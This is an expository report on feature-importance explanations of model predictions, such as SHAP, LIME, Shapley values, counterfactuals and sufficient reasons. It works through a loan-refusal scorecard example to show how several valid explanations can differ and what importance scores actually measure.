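# How explanations of model predictions convey feature importance, and whether users can choose among valid explanations

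## Explaining one prediction by its features

A feature-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's output in terms of the inputs that influenced it. These inputs are called features, and they can be things like an applicant's income, a patient's blood pressure, or a word in an email. People ask for such explanations because the models themselves are hard to understand. A model's internal state may consist of millions of interdependent values, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter noted in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), and the full rationale for a decision may be too complex for anyone to understand.

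The person who receives an explanation is called the explainee, a term Miller (2017) uses in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 social-science publications on how people explain things to one another. One of the survey's main findings is that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number and treat those as the explanation. Someone explaining a model's prediction also has to choose which features to mention.

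It also matters whether an explanation is about a prediction or a decision. For most models, the prediction is a number, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will default. The decision is the action that follows, depending on whether the number passes a threshold. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) insisted on keeping the two apart in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. A lender may grant credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, so refusing credit is not the same as predicting default.

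### A loan refusal

Suppose a lender scores every applicant by starting at 100 points and subtracting a fixed amount for each of four shortcomings. Approval requires at least 60 points. One applicant has all four shortcomings.

| Feature | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 |
| Low income | 20 |
| Low savings | 15 |
| Short time in the job | 5 |

She loses 70 points, scores 30, and the lender refuses her. The prediction is the score of 30 and the decision is the refusal.

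The set-up is simpler than a real one but not far from it. In a conventional credit scorecard, each characteristic of the applicant's record contributes its own points to the total, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, described. Newer models, which combine many small decision trees, let the effect of one characteristic vary with the rest of the record. In the loan example the points simply add up, and nothing about the model is hidden. Even so, the applicant could truthfully hear any of the following when she asks why the lender turned her down:

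- Late payments cost you more than anything else, 30 of the 70 points you lost.
- Without the late payments you would have got the loan.
- With a higher income and more savings you would have got the loan, late payments and all.
- The lender refuses everyone who has both late payments and a low income, whatever their savings and time in the job.
- Compared with an approved applicant who also paid late but had no other shortcoming, your low income counted against you most.

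The arithmetic confirms each explanation. Removing the late payments raises her score to exactly 60. Better income and savings restore 35 points, which raises it to 65. Late payments and low income together subtract 50 points, so nobody with both can score above 50. The approved applicant in the last explanation scored 70, and the 40-point difference between the two women comes from income (20), savings (15) and time in the job (5).

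An explanation is valid if its claims about the model are true under the explanation's own definition, and all five explanations are valid. Validity in this sense concerns only the model, so the explanations remain valid even if the lender is wrong to take 20 points off for a low income or has her income wrong in its files.

More realistic systems behave the same way. Fernández-Loría and colleagues gave three explanations for one credit denial in their example: the loan amount was above average, the annual income was below average, and the credit-bureau scores were below average. Changing any one of these to its average value, with everything else unchanged, would have reversed the denial.

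### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

The sentences the applicant might hear belong to three forms of explanation. One of them, feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the answer to a user who asks which features mattered and by how much. The table of lost points is an attribution, and the remark that late payments lost her the most points summarizes it. Two well-known methods of computing such numbers for complex models are SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model around the prediction. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists both among the common methods. Among the studies covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), SHAP was the most used method, appearing in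 17, and 55 studies gave users explanations from only one method.

An attribution always needs a reference, the case or group of cases against which it measures each contribution. The figures 30, 20, 15 and 5 measure the applicant's distance from someone with a spotless record, who scores 100. If the reference is instead an approved applicant who also has late payments, the late payments contribute nothing and low income contributes most. Sudjianto and Burakov found this effect in a simulation of credit-bureau data. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to her shortfall when the reference was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Her record and the model stayed the same, but her use of revolving credit contributed most when the reference was passing applicants with delinquency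 histories more like hers, who on average used 27 percent of their credit.

A counterfactual explanation is a set of feature changes that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. In this report's loan example, the sentence about having no late payments is a counterfactual, and so is the one about income and savings. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also require that the set contain no unnecessary changes. "No late payments and a longer time in the job" therefore does not qualify, because having no late payments would have been enough to change the decision. A counterfactual describes only how the lender's software would respond to different inputs, not whether a higher income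 makes people repay their debts.

A rule states conditions under which the model's prediction stays the same. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early method that searches for the shortest set of conditions, such as an education no higher than high school, that keeps the prediction the same with high probability. The loan rule about late payments and low income is stricter because it holds without exception. Rules don't assign amounts to features, so the applicant learns that her late payments and low income were enough to determine the prediction, but not which of them weighed more.

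Attributions usually describe the prediction, while counterfactuals and rules can describe the decision directly, and a feature may affect the prediction without affecting the decision. The applicant's short time in her job lowers her score by 5 points, but those 5 points never change the decision, whichever of the other three shortcomings are present. The closest case is an applicant with low income and low savings, who scores 65 without the deduction and 60 with it, and gets the loan either way. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built a more striking case, a formula with three features that gives a score of 22 when a positive decision requires only 1. SHAP assigns 10 of the 22 points to one feature and 6 to each of the others. The feature with 10 points has no effect on the decision, because it adds to the score only when another feature has already raised the score to the threshold.

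The explanations so far are local because they concern one applicant's result. Global explanations describe a model's behaviour over a whole population. Permutation importance, another method on the *XAI-Arena* list, is global because it measures how much a feature contributes to the model's overall accuracy. Local and global rankings can differ without either being wrong. If only two applicants in a hundred have late payments, that feature will matter little to the lender's results as a whole, but it will still be the largest item on this applicant's list. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan model in which income is enough to account for one applicant's result but has low relevance across all applicants, because the outcomes depend on how features interact.

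### Which factors are relevant

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) observe in *Explanation Navigator* that any one explanation gives a selective view of the model, and that different needs call for different methods. Wachter and colleagues listed three aims for the person receiving an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result. Mittelstadt and colleagues add the people who build such systems, who want to know whether the model works as intended and complies with the law.

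The attribution works well for an applicant who only wants to understand why the lender refused her. It shows how much each factor counted against her, with late payments counting most.

For someone who wants to contest the refusal, whether a deduction was justified matters more than its size. Suppose the late payments belong to another customer with a similar name. Correcting the file returns 30 points, just enough to reverse the refusal. Correcting a mistake in her recorded income would return only 20 and leave her at 50, which is still too low. But she has to spot the mistake herself, and Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in data.

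Huang and Grote are mainly concerned with features that a decision-maker should not use at all. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. By the usual measure the extra year is the smaller change, so a program that looks for the smallest change would report it. But the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to help people both contest a decision and improve their chances, since the features that make a decision objectionable tend to be hard to change. The argument is strongest for race, sex and age. It is weaker when the complaint is about a wrong entry in a file, because correcting that entry can also change the decision.

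Recourse is a change the affected person can make that would obtain the decision she wants. If the late payments are really hers, she cannot undo them, so the most important feature on the list does not help her. She can work on income and savings, which rank second and third, but she would have to improve both. Changing one feature can also change another. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a person who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment. They also compare an applicant who needs credit at once with one who can wait. If either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the job would be enough, and a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant who can wait should just wait.

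Checking the model is mostly a job for developers, auditors and regulators. Huang and Grote call this purpose justification. It concerns the model's use on everyone it may affect, so global explanations suit it. An auditor might be most interested in the smallest number in the table, which is for time in the job. This feature never changes a decision under this scorecard, so the auditor could reasonably ask why the lender collects it.

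The relevant factor in a lending decision is late payments for one purpose, income and savings for another, and time in the job for a third. Mittelstadt and colleagues concluded from research on human explanation that a feature's relevance depends on the interests and expectations of the person receiving the explanation, as well as on its statistical weight. Barocas and colleagues compared counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give rejected applicants, which are the factors that counted most against them. They found no natural way to choose between the two, and noted that people rarely discuss the choice or even recognise that there is one.

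### Two questions about importance

An explanation therefore succeeds if the applicant learns from it how much each factor mattered and if knowing this helps her pick out the factors relevant to her purpose.

Knowing which features mattered most in a decision does not necessarily tell a user how to change it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that annual income and loan amount were the two most important features in her refusal. She still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether she would have to change both, or whether she would be refused even then. The applicant in the earlier loan example can work this out, but only because she knows the points, the threshold and that the points add up. She would know none of these things with most models.

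She could still use feature importance as a rough guide to which explanations deserve attention. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, proposed testing whether users would discount counterfactuals built on unimportant features and focus on those that include important ones. In the loan example, this would lead her to focus on the counterfactual about late payments, which she can do nothing about, and discount the one about income and savings.

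## What an importance score measures

To use importance as a guide, people need to know what the number measures. For instance, the applicant's short time in her job has an importance of 5 when measured on the score and 0 when measured on the decision. Methods also differ in how far they move from her actual record and in what they substitute for a feature they leave out. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a ranking should state its assumptions.

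### Importance across a population

Permutation importance, the global measure of how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, comes from Leo Breiman's work on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

model reliance = average error with the feature scrambled ÷ average error with the original data

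To compute a model's reliance on late payments, a lender takes past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, randomly shuffles the late-payment entries among them, and runs the model again. If the model is wrong about 10 borrowers in 100 with the true entries and 20 in 100 with the shuffled ones, its reliance on late payments is 20 divided by 10, or 2. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. The ratio can fall below 1 when the model has a feature's effect backwards, so that shuffling the feature reduces errors.

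The ratio helps someone decide which data the lender should collect carefully, but an applicant who wants to know what counted against her needs a local measure.

### Sensitivity to small changes

The simplest local measure is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient for income is 2 points per £1,000, an extra £100 raises the output by about 0.2 points.

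The gradient for the applicant's income is zero, even though her low income takes 20 points off her score. The lender's deduction is fixed, so a slightly higher income leaves her score at 30 unless she is right at the cut-off. The gradient is correct about small changes, but the change that would help her is larger. Gradients have this problem with decisions in general, because a decision jumps from refusal to approval at the threshold and is flat everywhere else.

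### LIME

LIME makes larger changes to the input and summarizes their effects with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, since it only needs to run the model and see what comes out. For a program that sorts texts by topic, it works like this:

1. Describe the text in terms a person can read, as a list of words that are present or absent, even if the model uses something less readable internally.
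2. Create variants of the text by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Pick a limited number of words and fit a linear formula to the weighted results. The coefficient of each word is its importance.

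Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of the texts held out from training. For one text, LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training texts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A reader who sees that list of words knows at once not to trust the classifier, despite its high accuracy.

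LIME's inventors pointed out two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the original input, a linear formula may not describe it well. In the loan scorecard, however, the points add up, so LIME returns 30, 20, 15 and 5 whatever the value of σ, as long as it is allowed to use all four features.

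### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. When it is applied to a prediction, the features are the participants. They are added one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it is added. That change can depend on which features are already present, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

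Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

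In the loan example, v(S) can be the score of an applicant who has only the shortcomings in S. A given shortcoming always lowers the score by the same amount, regardless of the applicant's other shortcomings, so averaging doesn't change that amount and the Shapley values are the points lost: 30, 20, 15 and 5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. They noticed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all produce explanations of the same form: a base value plus one number per feature. They then listed three properties that such an explanation should have:

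- Local accuracy: the base value and the contributions add up to the actual prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever other features are present, its number does not go down.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. This is the main argument for SHAP over other methods, and it is a strong one for anyone who accepts those three properties.

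But the result holds only for a given v, and few models can run with some inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over all cases that match the known values. That average is hard to estimate, so they also offered a shortcut that treats the features as independent and fills in missing values from other records, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions generally agree only if the features are independent.

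Suppose half of all applicants have late payments, and all of those applicants live in one district. The scorecard ignores the district. The average applicant loses 15 points for late payments and this applicant loses 30, which leaves a difference of 15 points to explain. The shortcut assigns all 15 to late payments and none to the district. Lundberg and Lee's original definition assigns 7.5 to each, because knowing the district is as informative as knowing about the late payments. Both answers satisfy the three properties. An applicant who wants to know what the lender's software uses should get the first answer. The second is useful to someone trying to guess her score from partial information.

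Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. SHAP software usually estimates them from samples, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that repeated runs on the same case can rank the features differently.

### The same applicant, measured on the decision

A feature's importance to the decision is measured using 0 for a refusal and 1 for an approval in place of the score. The calculation starts from the applicant's actual record and corrects one shortcoming at a time to find which correction brings her to the 60 points needed for approval. Time in the job is never that correction, whatever the order, so it is not in the table.

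| Order of repairs | Score after each repair, up to approval | Repair that brings approval |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, income, savings | 60 | Late payments |
| Late payments, savings, income | 60 | Late payments |
| Income, late payments, savings | 50, 80 | Late payments |
| Savings, late payments, income | 45, 75 | Late payments |
| Income, savings, late payments | 50, 65 | Savings |
| Savings, income, late payments | 45, 65 | Income |

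Late payments determine the lender's decision in four of the six orders, and income and savings in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for late payments, 1/6 each for income and savings, and 0 for the fourth feature. Starting with an applicant with no shortcomings and adding them one at a time until the lender refuses gives the same values.

Late payments account for 43 percent of the lost points but two thirds of the decision. Low income takes away more points than low savings, yet the two contribute equally to the refusal because each contributes only in combination with the other.

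LIME can also explain the decision, but here its scores depend on σ. If σ is so small that only single repairs count, late payments get 1 and everything else gets 0, since no other single repair leads to approval. If all combinations of repairs count equally, late payments get 3/4, because every combination that repairs them leads to approval, compared with a quarter of the combinations that do not.

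| Measure of importance for the decision | Late payments | Income | Savings | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, counting single repairs only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, counting all combinations equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The scores in the middle row add up to 1.25, which violates local accuracy because repairs can at most turn one refusal into one approval, a change of 1. Lundberg and Lee worked out how to weight the variants so that LIME's regression produces the Shapley values. Their method gives the largest weights to variants with very few or nearly all of the features. All three rows rank the features in the same order, apart from ties, so the applicant would draw much the same lesson from any of them, but she could not count on that with more features and a less orderly model.

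### Weights and decisions

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give two arguments against using importance weights to explain decisions. One is that a feature can change the score a lot without moving it across the threshold, so a heavily weighted feature may have no effect on the decision. This is true of the top-ranked feature in their three-feature formula. One remedy is to compute the weights on the decision instead of the score, as above, which reduces that feature's weight to zero.

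Their other argument, that weights do not show which changes would alter a decision, applies even after that correction. Importance methods average a feature's effects across many combinations of the other features into one number, and two decision rules can have the same averages even when quite different changes would alter their decisions.

The loan example shows this. Suppose the lender raises the pass mark from 60 to 75. Clearing up the late payments would now raise the applicant's score only to 60, and improving both her income and her savings would raise it only to 65, so she has to clear up the late payments and improve either her income or her savings. Late payments are now decisive in every order except the two in which they come first, so the Shapley values are still 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. An applicant who knew only these values could not tell whether clearing up the late payments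 would be enough.

A weight of zero can be just as ambiguous. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a rule with three features whose Shapley values for the decision are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, yet changing the third feature alone reverses the decision. That feature pushes towards the decision in two of the six orders in which the features can be added and against it in two others, so its effects cancel out.

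They found the same pattern in real data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained a model on 70 percent of 71,938 three-year loans at 13 percent interest to predict default from 12 features. A simulated lender refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 23 percent. SHAP, applied to the decision, ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals they examined. Two of the four applicants had the same most important features, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had fifteen. The only one they shared was that the loan was too large.

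The researchers then allowed only the loan amount and the income to vary for the applicant with fifteen. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either to its average value would have reversed the refusal. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but the weights stayed at 0.5 each.

The study simulates refusals because its data contain only loans that Lending Club issued. This hardly matters for the argument, which depends on arithmetic and not on how any particular lender behaves, but the study cannot show how often real applicants would be misled. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also say that the methods were not designed to explain decisions, and they consider SHAP a well-founded way to explain predictions.

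### What the axioms guarantee

Even for predictions, people usually want more from an importance score than a fair division of the total. They take a positive number to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a number near zero to mean that the feature has no effect. In one study of clinical trials, certain eligibility criteria had Shapley values close to zero, and the researchers concluded that these criteria made no difference to the treatment's measured benefit.

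*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the reference cases (local accuracy). It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

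The theorem treats the user as someone running a test. For example, she might use only the attribution to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. Her decision rule has a worst-case rate of correct answers over models in which the score would rise, and another over models in which it would fall. For any rule, these two rates add up to at most 1, the total she would get by tossing a coin.

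Even when a model has only one feature, that feature's importance score doesn't tell an applicant whether a small change in it would raise or lower her credit score. If the feature is income, completeness requires its importance score to equal her credit score minus the average credit score. Suppose two lenders both give her 30 points and both have an average of 50, so income gets −20 from each. A small raise could still improve her credit score with one lender and lower it with the other. The averages can match despite this difference because they also depend on how each lender scores applicants with very different incomes.

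The proof requires some reference cases outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of possible models flexible enough to vary in this way. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but scorecards are not. If an applicant knows that a scorecard adds up points, she can use the attribution to work out exactly how much each improvement would raise her score.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the models people actually train are better behaved than the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For individual cases, they checked whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output responds much to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did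 much better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did much better than chance on images. The researchers suspect that the tabular models were simpler.

None of this contradicts Lundberg and Lee's proof. Sarpong and Commey describe the impossibility result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP does satisfy the requirements in question. Those requirements concern how to divide a total among the features, and none of them concerns what happens when a feature changes. They are a good reason to prefer Shapley values to another way of dividing the same total, but not to expect the result to answer the applicant's question.

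*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to other kinds of explanation. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex class. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative about trees known to be shallow. Counterfactuals are also uninformative when the model could be any smooth function, and become informative once there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. This test is stricter than most applicants need, because a single counterfactual may reveal little about the rest of the model and still show an applicant one change that would reverse the decision.

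Correlated features cause a different problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features form one correlated group, separate scores for each feature cannot represent even some very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the loan decision, one score for income and savings together would convey information that no pair of separate scores can.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that for a model with ten features whose output cannot change too fast, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of cases where a 5 percent change in the features moves the output by over 1 percent, with no false alarms. For the loan scorecard, which has four yes-or-no features, 16 runs are enough to answer every question of this kind. The lender can run its model as often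 as this requires, but the applicant usually cannot run it.

### Irrelevant features with non-zero weights

Another criticism of Shapley values comes from comparing them with sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does so. The applicant's refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons: late payments with low income, and late payments with low savings. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, so time in the job is irrelevant.

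*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports several kinds of models in which exact Shapley values conflict with relevance. In some, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value, or even a larger one than a relevant feature. In others, a relevant feature gets zero. Both errors can occur in the same case. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two features, A and B, and the case to explain is A = 1, B = 1.

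| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of B, so A is relevant and B is not. If v(S) is the average output over the rows that match the known values, it is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when only A is known, 1.25 when only B is known, and 1 when both are known. Adding A first raises the average by 0.25 and adding it after B lowers the average by 0.25, so A's Shapley value is 0. Adding B first raises the average by 0.5 and adding it after A changes nothing, so B's Shapley value is 0.25.

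A defender of Shapley values can reply that these are two different measures of importance and need not agree. The value for B correctly describes how knowing B shifts the expected output. Huang and Marques-Silva rejected this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) because a feature with a value of zero can matter most for the prediction, while the feature with the largest value can be useless both for explaining the prediction and for changing it. They also argued that such cases refute the interpretations researchers had used to justify Shapley values.

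The reply successfully defends the arithmetic, but it gives up what makes the scores attractive, which is that they seem to show how much each feature mattered. Readers who see a zero next to A will conclude that A did not matter, even though changing A is the only way to change the output. To avoid this mistake, they would have to know that the score describes shifts in an average.

The problem also occurs in models whose output doesn't jump. The examples could be criticized as artificial because they have a few yes-or-no inputs and outputs chosen to make the effects cancel, but *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends them to regression models, and Létoffé and colleagues describe a version whose output varies continuously and at a limited rate. These results don't show how often the problem comes up in models that people use.

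### Repaired scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025), by Huang, Marques-Silva and their co-authors, keeps the Shapley formula and attributes the errors entirely to the choice of v. It proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are a sufficient reason for the outcome and to 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit whenever adding it makes a set sufficient. Shapley and Shubik measured the power of voters in a committee in much the same way, by counting how often a voter turns a losing group into a winning one.

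In the example with A and B, this gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0. In general, a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) adds that two decision trees that always make the same predictions also get the same corrected scores, even if their structures differ. For the loan refusal, the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, the same as the ordinary Shapley values for the decision. The scores match because each shortcoming can only hurt an applicant, so no contributions cancel out.

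Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object that the repair ignores sets that aren't sufficient. Such a set may still rule out many of the input changes that would alter the outcome, and they propose new scores that give features credit for this. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests borrowing the methods database researchers use to measure how responsible each entry is for a query's answer.

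Checking whether a set of feature values is sufficient takes too long for a complex model. Létoffé and colleagues describe a tool called nuSHAP that checks only a sample of cases. It accepts a set as sufficient if no case in the sample has those values but a different outcome, so it can wrongly accept a set when the sample lacks a counterexample.

One paper compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that puts most weight on the top few features and equals 1 when the rankings match. Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. On most of the larger datasets the rankings had little in common, but the paper's conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is too strong for the iris data and for another small dataset where agreement averaged about 0.7. The comparison cannot show which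 ranking is more useful, since the tools measure different things.

The repair gives zero a clear meaning, which helps anyone deciding which features to ignore. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' argument about combinations still applies, because the applicant's corrected scores remain 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0 when the pass mark rises from 60 to 75. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) takes a more direct approach, measuring how likely she is to get the loan by changing only one feature. Late payments would score 1 on that measure at a pass mark of 60, if she could undo them, and 0 at 75.

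## Why one prediction has many valid explanations

A loan applicant can receive several valid explanations for the same refusal. This can happen for different reasons, and the possible remedies depend on the reason. The lending rule may offer more than one way to qualify. The explanation may depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The software may compute explanations from random samples, so the results can vary between runs. The lender could also have chosen another model that predicts defaults just as well but explains the refusal differently.

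### More than one way to pass

The applicant can pass by clearing up her late payments or by improving both her income and her savings. Any other set of repairs that works must contain one of these two sets, because improving income and time in the job restores only 25 of the 30 points she needs, and improving savings and time in the job restores only 20. Her minimal counterfactuals are therefore {late payments} and {income, savings}.

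Her minimal sufficient reasons are {late payments, income} and {late payments, savings}. Each pair loses her more than 40 points, so the lender would refuse her even with a perfect record on everything else. She has no other minimal sufficient reasons. Late payments and a short time in the job together lose her only 35 points, and the three shortcomings other than late payments lose her exactly 40, which leaves her with 60, enough to get the loan.

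In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal counterfactuals, and vice versa, so either list can be worked out from the other. A hitting set of a family of sets has at least one member in common with each of them.

To see why, suppose some of her shortcomings must stay as they are and she may repair any of the others. She can get the loan only if the ones she may repair include a complete counterfactual. The shortcomings that must stay therefore guarantee a refusal exactly when they include at least one member of every counterfactual. They must include late payments to block {late payments}, and either income or savings to block {income, savings}. The two sufficient reasons are therefore {late payments, income} and {late payments, savings}.

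Conversely, since each sufficient reason guarantees a refusal, the applicant has to fix at least one shortcoming in each to get the loan. Both include late payments, so fixing those is enough. Otherwise she has to fix low income, which is in one, and low savings, which is in the other.

A single sufficient reason can mislead. Suppose an applicant is refused a loan, and her late payments and low income are enough for the refusal, but so are her late payments and low savings. If she hears only the first reason, she might expect a higher income to get her the loan, when she would still be refused because of her late payments and low savings.

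The theorem covers a change to any other outcome. If the lender could also refer an application to a human, the hitting sets of the sufficient reasons for her refusal would show what it takes to avoid refusal, but not what it takes to be approved. This distinction doesn't matter when approval and refusal are the only outcomes.

If fixing one feature, such as late payments, is enough by itself to change the prediction, that feature must therefore appear in every sufficient reason. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason exactly when it appears in at least one minimal counterfactual. Time in the job appears in no minimal explanation of either kind.

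Four features give two sets of each kind, but the number can grow very fast as features are added. Suppose a lender starts from 100 points and deducts 5 for each of 20 shortcomings, an applicant has all 20, and the pass mark is 50. Fixing any ten of them would get the applicant approved, so there are 184,756 minimal counterfactuals. Any eleven shortcomings guarantee a refusal, so there are 167,960 minimal sufficient reasons.

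One list can also be short when the other is long. If the 20 shortcomings form ten pairs and the lender approves anyone who fixes both shortcomings in a pair, there are only ten minimal counterfactuals. A sufficient reason consists of one shortcoming from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sufficient reasons.

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) shows the same imbalance in decision trees, which many people consider among the easiest models to understand. A computer can list all the minimal counterfactuals of a tree's decision in a reasonable time, but the number of minimal sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. The decision for one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient reasons, some with few pixels in common. Keeping only the shortest ones doesn't always help, since there can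 be exponentially many of those too.

Models of ordinary tabular data have fewer explanations per prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal sufficient reason and minimal counterfactual for each case in six datasets, using models made of many small decision trees. The average case had 59 sufficient reasons and 67 counterfactuals in a dataset of German credit applicants, but only about two of each in a second lending dataset, as in the loan example.

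Some of these explanations are superfluous because the method ignores how features depend on each other. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives the example of a decision that applies to all women, so being a woman is a sufficient reason for it. Being pregnant also guarantees the outcome, but only because everyone who is pregnant in the example is a woman, so the second explanation adds nothing. The paper also shows that there can be exponentially many such redundant explanations.

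Apart from these, the variety of valid explanations comes from the model itself. The lender's rule has two ways to pass, so an explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

### Whom the applicant is compared with

An attribution depends on a reference as well as on the rule. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with its average applicant. Six in ten of the people in the comparison have late payments, none has a low income, a third have low savings, and all are new in their jobs. On average they lose 18 points for late payments, 0 for low income, 5 for low savings and 5 for a new job. Subtracting these averages from her own losses gives a new set of contributions.

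| Reference | Late payments | Income | Savings | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a spotless record | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| The average applicant | 12 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| An approved applicant who also paid late | 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Low income now ranks first, although the lender still deducts more for late payments than for anything else. Late payments account for less of the difference between her and the others because most of the others have them too.

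The 12 points are themselves an average. Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019), an earlier paper with the same title as the one on repaired scores, shows that when missing values come from a group of reference cases, the Shapley values are the average of the values computed against each member of the group. The applicant's late payments contribute 0 points when compared with someone who also paid late and 30 when compared with someone who did not, so no single comparison gives 12.

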